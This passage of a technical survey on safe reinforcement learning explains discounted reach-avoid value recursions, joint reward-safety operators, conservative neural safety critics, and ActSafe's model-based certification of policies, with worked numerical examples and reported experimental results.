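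*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) compared a sum of costs with a version of the worst margin. A simulated point moved steadily upwards, and the agent could steer it only sideways, past obstacles and into a target box. With the sum, the agent learned a reasonable safe region only if the penalty for a collision was large enough, and even then it often passed close to obstacles. When the obstacles were replaced with two thin ones, the agent trained on the sum failed to avoid them from the region directly below. The worst-margin version got nearly all starting positions right. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the discount factor was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the worst margin, so a collision 100 steps away kept less than 1% of its weight in the sum.

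### What the discount does

The worst-margin recursion can have more than one solution. Suppose the agent can only stand still in a state with a margin of 3. The correct value is 3, but the recursion becomes $V = \min\{3, V\}$, which every number up to 3 satisfies, including −100. If a learning algorithm starts with one of the wrong values, applying the recursion leaves that value unchanged.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor:

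$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode stops immediately, and only the present margin counts. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the recursion for the agent that stands still is now $V = 0.3 + 0.9\min\{3, V\}$, and its only solution is $V = 3$.

More generally, the discount makes the update a *contraction*. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $D$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma D$ after one update of every state, because the first term is the same for both and taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase the difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 updates reduce this bound to about 0.5% of $D$. The update therefore has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimates.

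The disadvantage is that the solution is no longer exactly the worst future margin. For example, suppose an agent has no choice of action and moves from state A to B and then to C, where it stays. The margins are 3, 1 and −1, so A and B are harmless in themselves but lead to failure.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present margin | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst future margin | −1 | −1 | −1 |
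| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.42 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of B is $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot (-1) = -0.8$, and the value of A is $0.1 \cdot 3 + 0.9 \cdot (-0.8) = -0.42$. All three states have negative values, so the recursion correctly marks them as unsafe. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the present margin has too much weight. A has a value of 1.5 and wrongly counts as safe. B has a value of zero, which also counts as safe under the usual convention.

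A discount of 0.9 also fails if the danger is further away. If the margin is 1 for $k$ steps and then drops to −1 permanently, the value at the start is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is positive for any failure seven or more steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is positive for any failure 69 or more steps away. A robot that makes 60 decisions per second takes 69 steps in little more than a second.

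The error is always optimistic, because the present margin is never lower than the worst future margin and mixing it in can only raise the value. Even an exact solution of this recursion is therefore not a pessimistic bound. The solution approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so practitioners usually start training with a low discount factor and raise it gradually. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the discounted recursion for situations much like the braking example.

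### Discounts that don't enlarge the safe set

Discounting is conservative if the agent has to reach a target as well as avoid failure. An episode that stops before the agent arrives now counts as unsuccessful, so discounting can only shrink the set of successful states. Hsu and colleagues prove that this holds for every discount factor below 1 and that, under mild conditions, the set grows to its true size as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They point out that the recursion for safety alone has no such guarantee. If the target is the safe seed, success means returning to it without failing, which is the returnability requirement.

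*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related value for arriving safely at a known base set. If outcomes are certain, a policy's value is $\beta^k$ if it arrives after $k$ steps, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, and 0 if it fails first or never arrives. The discount changes the size of the value but not whether it is positive.

El-Hajj and colleagues keep the sign correct by multiplying the future margin by the discount instead of mixing in the present one. They state their results for reaching a target and note that the same arguments apply to avoiding failure. For a system that moves in steps, the avoidance version is

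$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

On the chain with $\gamma = 0.5$, this gives −0.25, −0.5 and −1, which correctly classifies all three states as unsafe. The update is still a contraction. In numerical experiments, the learned values agreed closely with those from conventional solvers. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead obtains an exact boundary from a sum of running costs.

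An exact boundary is less useful if the estimates are imprecise. With the multiplied margin, a state that can stay safe forever has a value of 0, because its discounted margins shrink towards zero. A state that leads to a margin of −1 after 100 steps has a value of about −0.00003 if $\gamma = 0.9$. The sign is correct, but an error of 0.01 in a neural network's estimates would hide the difference between the two states.

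### Learning the values with a network

One-step updates carry danger backward slowly. Suppose an algorithm starts with the present margins of the chain, 3, 1 and −1, and uses $\gamma = 0.9$. After one update of every state, B has its correct value of −0.8, but A is at 1.2 and still looks safe. A becomes negative only after the second update. A failure 100 steps away would take 100 updates of every state to affect A's value. A recursion that starts from present margins therefore treats a state as safe until the updates show a failure ahead, unlike SafeOpt, which treats a point as unsafe until the data certify it.

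Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, speed this up by using longer stretches of a recorded path. They draw a random number of steps $n$, take the worst margin over those steps, and include the network's estimate for the final state with probability $\delta^n$, which falls as the stretch gets longer. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the average length (100 steps if $\lambda = 0.99$, before any cut-off), and $\delta$ keeps the learning stable. The recursion of Fisac and colleagues uses a single discount factor to control both accuracy and stability, so improving one makes the other worse.

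The experimenters tested the method on a simulated and a real humanoid robot that had to balance and avoid collisions. It predicted both the boundary of the safe set and the size of the margin better than one-step learning did. But it estimates the safety of an already trained policy, and to get enough examples of danger, the experimenters pushed the robot towards unsafe states at the start of each episode. This is reasonable for building a warning system in a simulator, but it is the opposite of safe exploration. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same difficulty more generally, noting that these values take many samples to learn, which is a problem when safety has to hold during learning and attempts are limited.

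A network can also predict success for a policy that fails, which the exact discounted values would never do. Hsu and colleagues measured how often their network predicted that the agent would reach the target safely but the learned policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. They recommend simulating the policy from the current state instead of relying on the network's prediction, which removes false successes if the simulator is accurate. Other methods, covered in later sections, train the network to give pessimistic estimates or correct its values afterwards with separate data (conformal correction).

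### One value for reward and safety

A common way to use a safety value is as a filter that replaces the agent's action whenever it would be unsafe. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent trained without regard to safety keeps pushing against the boundary, so the filter makes abrupt corrections. Their *joint Bellman operator* combines reward and safety in a single value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Without the disturbances that the full version includes, it is

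$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),\, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\left\{r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],\ Y(s,a)\right\}$$

$Y(s,a)$ is the discounted worst future margin if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its current policy. It caps how much the agent can gain from future reward.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the present margin is 100. Accelerating earns 10 now and leads to a state worth 50, but it ends in a collision, so $Y = -5$. Braking earns 1 now and leads to a state worth 20, with $Y = 80$. On reward alone, accelerating is worth $10 + 0.9 \cdot 50 = 55$ and braking is worth 19. With the cap, accelerating is worth $0.1 \cdot 10 + 0.9 \cdot (-5) = -3.5$. Braking is still worth 19 because its safety value is too high for the cap to take effect, so the agent brakes.

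The cap can also distort the choice between safe actions. If braking had a safety value of 10, its joint value would drop from 19 to 9.1, although it would be just as safe. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the safety margin by a large number $K$. Their proof requires

$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta_\Omega}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta_\Omega$ is the lowest safety value, before multiplication, that the safe policies have anywhere in the safe region. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta_\Omega = 0.01$, $K$ must be at least 10,100. If the safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite $K$ is enough for the theorem.

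The two values also depend on each other, because the policy comes from $Q$, $Y$ evaluates that policy, and $Y$ in turn affects $Q$. A tiny change in $Q$ can make a different action the best one and so change $Y$ abruptly. The algorithm therefore learns $Y$ faster than $Q$. The policy then hardly changes while $Y$ adjusts to it, and the updates to $Q$ always use an up-to-date safety value.

Rao and colleagues prove, for finitely many states, actions and disturbances, that this procedure converges to the highest reward any safe policy can achieve. They also prove that in the long-run dynamics of learning, a safe policy stays safe as it improves. But the learner must get close to a $Q$ that already separates safe actions from unsafe ones throughout the largest safe region, which is more demanding than SafeOpt's requirement of a few safe points. The proof also assumes that $Y$ is clearly negative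 for every action that might lead out of this region. Heavy discounting can violate this assumption, as the chain showed, and so can chance, because $Y$ averages over outcomes. If an action leads to a safety value of 1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest, the average is 0.98, and the action looks safe.

One test of the theory used a small problem that a computer can solve exactly. An object moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest at 1.2. The problem has about 60,000 states and nine possible accelerations. With $K = 20{,}000$, the joint method matched the best safe policy exactly. With $K = 10{,}000$ it fell short by 0.54 on average, and with $K = 1{,}000$ by 5.6. A simpler method, which calculates reward and safety separately and then picks the most rewarding safe action, fell short by only 0.30. No method violated the constraint, so the joint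 method improved on the simpler one only when $K$ was very large.

In another experiment, a simulated cart balanced a pole on a track with limits at ±0.8 metres and earned reward for moving to the right. The learned safe set first grew towards the right-hand limit and only later approached its full size. This happens because $Y$ evaluates the reward-seeking policy, which mostly learns to be safe in the regions where it seeks reward. GoOSE also concentrates its exploration on states that might yield reward, but it certifies each state as safe before the agent may enter it. Here the safe set is only an estimate of where the current policy can stay safe, and it doesn't stop the agent from leaving.

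### Violations at test time and during training

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and called the result JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks, most of them with walking robots and some with a speed limit. An adversary pushed the robot's body, trying to make it fall or break the limit. Each violation counted as 1 per time step. They did five training runs per task and tested each final policy in 300 episodes.

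They compared JointSAC with a safety filter and with several methods for constrained Markov decision processes. Two of these, PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, raise the penalty on cost whenever the policy exceeds its budget, which was zero here. The table gives average reward and, after the slash, average cost per test episode for four of the tasks.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
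|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker with speed limit (v1) | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

The cost of 0.03 on Hopper was JointSAC's highest on any task, and on seven of the 11 its average cost was zero to two decimal places. The safety filter had equally low costs on most tasks but earned less reward on all but one. Some of the other methods earned more than JointSAC by breaking the rules more often. (The spread of the results suggests that the cost of 152.87 came almost entirely from one of the five training runs.)

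These are good results for a final policy, but they only concern the weakest of the three meanings of "safe", in which the agent may fail while it learns. Safe exploration depends on the violations during training, and Rao and colleagues report those only as curves, without totals. They describe JointSAC's training costs as near zero on only two of the three tasks without a speed limit. An average cost of 0.03 per episode would be almost invisible on a curve, but it would add up to 150 violations over the roughly 5 million training steps (5,000 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps).

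JointSAC also has no safe seed and no test that an action must pass before the agent tries it. The networks start with no information about which actions are dangerous, and the discount factor for safety starts at 0.85. With that discount factor and margins of 1 followed by −1, as before, a state five steps from failure looks safe even if its value is exact. The theory also requires the ratio of the learning rates to shrink to zero, but the safety network learned at just twice the rate of the joint one. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break the strict guarantee.

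Choosing $K$ also required trial and error, because the experimenters used the highest value for each task that caused no violations or unstable learning. In a simulator, testing a value that is too high only uses computing time, but on a real robot it would make the robot itself fail.

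## Neural safety critics that lean toward caution

Unlike JointSAC, an older group of methods tests each action before the agent takes it. These methods are *model-free*, so the agent learns from recorded transitions without a model that predicts the next state. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate the probability of failure for each state and action. Their algorithm, CSC, deliberately raises these estimates and rejects actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The raised estimate is meant to serve the same purpose as SafeOpt's pessimistic bound.

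### Raising the estimates

The agent receives a 1 when it fails, which ends the episode, and a 0 otherwise. It has no other information about safety. The critic $Q_C(s,a)$ learns from a store $D$ of past transitions, and its training loss is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

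The last term is ordinary critic training, with a target of 1 after a failure and otherwise $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action. The first two terms make the critic cautious, because minimising the loss lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took these terms from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and reversed their sign, because that method estimates reward, and a cautious estimate of reward is a low one.

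If the critic could set every estimate separately, the minimum of the loss would be at

$$Q_C(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_D(a|s)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ in the data. The estimate therefore rises most for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried.

Suppose a car braked in 80% of the recorded cases and swerved in 20%, and the current policy does each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for swerving rises by $0.05\,(0.5/0.2 - 1) = 0.075$, and the estimate for braking falls by about 0.019. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is about 0.028 higher than the target.

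### Rejecting actions and updating the policy

Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it if $Q_C(s,a) \le \epsilon$. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, as in the main experiments, $\epsilon$ is at most 0.0003. It is zero in the first round, because the algorithm starts with $\hat V = \chi$, and negative after any round with a failure rate above 3%. A neural network can hardly distinguish a risk of 0.0002 from one of 0.0004, so the agent probably often took the least risky of 100 proposals. That only requires the critic to rank actions correctly, but it doesn't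 certify any of them.

The policy update increases reward within two limits. The new policy must stay close to the old one, with an average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of at most $\delta$. The predicted failure rate must also stay within $\chi$:

$$\hat V + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big] \le \chi$$

Here $\hat A_C(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of how much riskier an action is than the old policy's average in the same state.

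Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy fails with a probability of at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error in $\hat V$, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average increase or decrease in risk that the new policy causes in any state. In general, all one can say about $\epsilon_C$ is that it is at most 2. With the experiments' settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction inside the brackets could then be as large as 28. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate by the same amount, but the algorithm caps its estimates at 1. The theorem shows how caution and small policy steps help, but it doesn't give a useful limit for these experiments.

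Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the cap of 100 draws also breaks the guarantee early in training. Without a cap, the agent would keep drawing forever if an overcautious critic rejected every proposal.

### Fewer failures, but not none

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point and a car each had to cross a maze, and failed if they spent 25 time steps in traps. In one task a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, and in another it had to push a block without leaving a marked rectangle. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, and started with a policy that already let it stand.

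Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with four other methods: a standard learner with no constraint, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a well-known method for constrained Markov decision processes (CPO), and a safety critic that used an ensemble of 20 networks instead of raised estimates. They plot failures as curves without giving totals, and report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the ensemble also reached failure rates near zero, but much later than CSC. A stricter $\chi$ reduced failures further and slowed learning.

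Even with $\chi = 0$ there were "quite a few failures", which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's large errors early in training. They consider zero failures impossible for an agent that learns purely online, because it has to fail to learn what failure is. Failures fell considerably when they gave the agent 1,000 labelled transitions from the car task in advance.

### Learning about failure somewhere else

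One way to avoid these early failures is to train the critic where failures do little harm. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a critic on an easier task or in a simulator, then use it to filter actions on the target task. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and about three times as often without the critic.

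The critic's estimates depend on which policy it evaluates. If the critic learns from a reckless early policy, even a careful action looks dangerous, because reckless actions follow it in the data. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which the critic already filters the actions. Their safety theorem assumes that the critic is exactly right and that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. On a harder task, in which a robot hand rotates a cube, the method dropped the cube least often but performed worse than the unconstrained learner.

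*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. A task policy seeks only reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The task policy learns as if its own proposal had caused what happened next. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed its task because it couldn't learn which proposals led to an intervention.

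The ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than with the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times better on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. But the critic and the recovery policy first had to learn from violations. To collect these, the experimenters deliberately steered the agent into obstacles or disturbed its movements. The training data contained between 363 and 3,466 transitions with violations for the simulated tasks and 649 for the surgical robot.

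The remaining violations had different causes. When the agent had to lift one block without toppling others, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of the violations. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violations, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger.

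An ensemble offers another source of caution. In Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues' *Leave no Trace* (2017), one policy attempts the task and another learns to return the robot to its starting state. If any network in an ensemble predicts that returning would go badly, the second policy takes over. On a task in which an arm pushed a puck, a single network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets, while ensembles of up to 50 networks learned the task with slightly fewer resets. This benefit may not come from using the worst estimate, since using the mean or even the most optimistic estimate made little difference on the continuous control tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble mostly helps by making less biased predictions in new states.

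### How optimistic errors spread

All these critics learn by *bootstrapping*, meaning the training target for one estimate contains another estimate. Suppose a state leads to failure with probability 0.4, but the critic estimates 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that leads there in ten steps gets an estimate of about 0.045 instead of 0.36. An underestimate at one state can therefore make the whole route to it look safe.

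A cautious policy is also most likely to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.2, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. If these errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates is 0.1 in three cases out of four and 0.3 in the other. The estimate for the action the policy picks therefore averages 0.15, which is too low, even though each action's estimate is right on average. The same problem affects CSC when it takes the least risky of 100 proposals.

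Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the critics' estimates in two standard constrained learning methods with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes, and found that the critics consistently and substantially underestimated the cost. Their method, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight of this extra cost rises when the critic has been underestimating the agent's actual costs and falls when it has been overestimating them.

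On eight navigation and running tasks, MICE had fewer violations than several recent constrained learners, with similar or better reward. However, the limit was usually 25 units of cost per episode of up to 1,000 steps, so an agent could do some harm in every episode without it counting as a violation. The main comparison doesn't include CSC or Recovery RL, and the results can't show whether MICE or CSC is safer because CSC used a different kind of limit, a 3% chance of failure.

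Several other recent critics use an ensemble to correct for underestimation:

- *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the cost estimate with the ensemble's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The underestimation it corrects came with frequent violations in a standard method.
- *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters actions by the highest of four cost estimates, and describes this as a heuristic.
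- *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) combines cautious cost estimates with a limit on the cost of exploring. It was safer in tests than other methods on tasks where reward and safety conflicted strongly, and on par or better elsewhere. Its main limitation is that the networks learn from highly correlated signals, so they may agree even in unfamiliar situations.

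Two methods change what the critic predicts. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits the average cost of only the worst outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) cautiously predicts whether the agent will stay safe for a fixed number of steps. It stores safe and unsafe transitions separately so that the critic trains on enough failures even when they become rare.

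### How caution accumulates

Bootstrapping adds up caution too. If training raises each target by a small amount $b$, the estimate for a perfectly safe state rises by

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $b = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 0.5, which is enough to make a critic that estimates probabilities reject nearly every action. With CSC's threshold of at most 0.0003, a constant $b$ of just over 0.000003 would be enough to do the same.

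In the braking car example, the average increase was 0.028 per step. If every state had that increase, the total would be 2.8, far above the cap of 1. Yet Bharadhwaj and colleagues found almost the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This would make sense if the filter mostly depended on how the critic ranked the actions, since a uniform increase doesn't change the ranking.

Gao and colleagues also tested uniform caution by replacing MICE's extra cost with a constant. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant doesn't indicate where the danger is. *Safety Modulation* (2025) corrects in the opposite direction, penalising large cost estimates to keep the critic from overstating future risk.

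A lower discount factor limits the accumulation but also gives less warning of a collision. A collision that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a value of $\gamma^k$, so an exact critic would trigger the recovery policy as soon as $\gamma^k$ exceeds the threshold. The table uses some of the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for Recovery RL, and its last row shows the maze with a more typical discount factor.

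| Task | Discount factor | Threshold | Warning before a certain collision | Total from 0.005 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 0.01 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0.011 |
| Lifting a block (with a learned model for recovery) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 0.033 |
| Maze, hypothetical | 0.99 | 0.15 | 188 steps | 0.5 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues observed this trade-off in their navigation tasks. A higher discount factor gave earlier warnings, but if it was too high, the estimated danger spread so far that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

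*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains an ensemble of critics to predict the worst future danger instead of the sum of future costs. In the discounted recursion for this worst-case value, a constant error of $b$ at every step can still accumulate to $b/(1-\gamma)$.

Excessive caution is also harder to correct than optimism. If the critic overestimates an action's risk, the agent avoids the action and collects no evidence that it is harmless, whereas failures eventually correct an underestimate, because the agent tries the action. In CSC the error can grow, because a rejected action becomes rarer in the data and the ratio $\pi/\pi_D$ rises until the policy stops proposing it.

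### The critic beside SafeOpt's bound

SafeOpt's lower bounds hold at every setting at once, so the algorithm can pick any certified setting without invalidating them. CSC's caution holds only on average over the policy's actions. *Conservative Q-Learning* proves the equivalent for reward, with a lower bound on the policy's expected value in a state but not on the value of each action. But CSC's filter tests actions individually. In the car example, the estimate for braking ended up below its target. If both actions had the same target, the filter would be more likely to let braking through than the other action.

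The critic's safe region can also shrink. In SafeOpt, a certified setting stays certified, but retraining a network can change its estimates everywhere, including in states with no new data. This helps after a failure, because the critic can reclassify an action as unsafe, which SafeOpt cannot do. However, if the region shrinks, a moving agent's way back may no longer pass the test. The agent may then be in a state where every action fails the test, in which case both CSC and Srinivasan and colleagues' method take the action with the lowest estimated risk.

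SafeOpt needs no failures because it starts from a safe seed and measures a margin that falls as it approaches the threshold. A critic trained on a binary failure signal gets no such warning before the first failure. Until then, predicting zero risk everywhere would match every recorded outcome, and only the added caution would push the estimate higher. Part of this difference comes from the signal rather than the network. In one version of the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the critic a penalty for each step in a trap, so it could learn about danger before the car failed.

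The critics also have no expanders, so their safe region grows only as a by-product of seeking reward. Srinivasan and colleagues come closest to the idea. Their agent practises where failures are tolerable, and there it prefers actions with a risk just below the threshold, which provide information about the boundary.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the lack of exploration by adding a second policy that seeks uncertain states with potentially high reward. This policy pursues reward if the *optimistic* cost estimate is within the limit, and reduces cost otherwise. If the limit is 25 and the estimate is 30 ± 10, the optimistic value is 20, so the policy pursues reward. SafeOpt would use the pessimistic value of 40, which fails the check.

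### What tuning costs

A practical reply to these objections is that a critic doesn't need a valid bound if a well-chosen threshold keeps failures rare. Experiments on the block-lifting task give this some support. Recovery RL had relatively few violations over a range of thresholds and was less sensitive to its settings than the comparison methods.

But the experimenters found those settings by training agents and counting failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor and threshold for each task to get the best ratio of successes to violations, and the reported violations come only from runs with the chosen settings. If a training run on a real robot has 20 failures, comparing five thresholds with three runs each would cause about 300 failures. Safe Bayesian optimisation also has this problem, since the first Mars experiment needed a tuned kernel.

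Srinivasan and colleagues tune the threshold and the discount factor during practice because they consider tuning on the real task unsafe. Failures during tuning then do less harm, but the chosen settings may not suit a harder task. The cube experiment also shows that the resulting filter can be too cautious.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) avoids separate tuning runs by adjusting the amount of caution during training. The method adds a penalty for uncertainty to the costs that a learned model predicts, and changes the size of the penalty according to the costs the agent incurs. MICE adjusts its extra cost in a similar way. The reported total then includes failures caused by a poor initial setting, but the agent still has to incur costs before the method can detect that it was not cautious enough.

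## Safe sets of policies defined through a learned model

A safety critic tests one action at a time while the agent is already moving, so its warning can come too late. The algorithm can instead check a whole policy before an episode begins. It simulates the policy in a learned model of the dynamics and lets the agent run it only if the policy's expected cost stays within budget under every model consistent with the data. The safe set then contains policies rather than states or actions.

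This brings reinforcement learning closer to the problem that SafeOpt solves, with policies as settings and episodes as trials. If someone resets the agent after each episode, the algorithm can run any certified policy next, and the last episode doesn't affect the new one. Premises 4 and 5 of the safety argument, which fail for a moving agent, therefore hold again. However, the method needs resets, and it certifies only a policy's expected cost, not the cost of each episode.

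One could also run SafeOpt directly on the parameters of a policy, but this works only when there are a handful of them. A model of the dynamics avoids this problem because its inputs are only the state and the action. For a pole on a moving cart, these are five numbers, however large the policy network is.

### How data from one policy certify another

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 25 per episode, and three models of its dynamics are still consistent with the data. In model 3, the tyres have very little grip.

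| Policy | Cost in model 1 | Cost in model 2 | Cost in model 3 | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Fast | 9 | 15 | 60 | 60 |

Only the slow policy qualifies. The car drives slowly for an episode, and the recorded movements are incompatible with model 3. Without that model, the pessimistic cost of the fast policy is 15, so the algorithm certifies it, although the car has never driven fast.

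Earlier methods extended safety estimates across space or backward in time. Here the estimates also extend from one policy to another, because both policies face the same unknown dynamics. This still relies on similarity between states and actions. For example, slow driving provides evidence about fast driving only if the model assumes the tyres behave similarly at both speeds.

### ActSafe's certification rule

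As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, developed an algorithm of this kind with a safety proof. ActSafe uses Gaussian processes to predict the next state, and assumes that Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the true dynamics at each step. Its set of plausible models, $\mathcal{M}_n$, contains every function that lies within the Gaussian process intervals of all episodes so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is the highest expected cost under any of them:

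$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi,f)$$

A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

This is SafeOpt's rule with a different distance. $D$ limits how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions in the state at step $t$, then

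$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c\Delta_t,\ 2C_{\max}\} + T C_{\max}\min\left\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\ 1\right\}\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The first term allows for the new action itself costing more. The second allows for its effect on the next state, which can shift by up to $L_f\Delta_t$. Noise spreads the next state out anyway, so a shift much smaller than $\sigma$ leaves its distribution almost unchanged. But the bound has to assume that any change in the distribution could affect the cost of the whole remaining episode, which may be as high as $TC_{\max}$.

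The safety proof is as short as SafeOpt's. If the true dynamics $f^*$ are among the plausible models, then

$$J_c(\pi,f^*) \le J_c(\pi',f^*) + D(\pi,\pi') \le P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

By induction from a safe seed of policies, every certified policy is within budget.

In practice, this rule would barely let the safe set grow. Take an episode of 100 steps, set $C_{\max}$, $L_c$ and $L_f$ to 1, and let the noise be 0.1. If the two policies' actions differ by $\Delta$ in every state, the distance is

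$$D = 100\left(\Delta + 100\cdot\frac{\Delta}{0.1}\right) = 100{,}100\,\Delta$$

If the certified policy has a pessimistic cost 5 below the budget, the new policy's actions may differ from the certified policy's by only about 0.00005. Changing every action by 1 would take about 20,000 expansions, even if a slack of 5 were available each time. Oddly, the rule allows larger changes when there is more noise, about 0.0005 with $\sigma = 1$.

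### Expanding first, then seeking reward

ActSafe explores in two stages. In the first, it ignores reward and runs the certified policy that promises to pass through the most uncertain states and actions:

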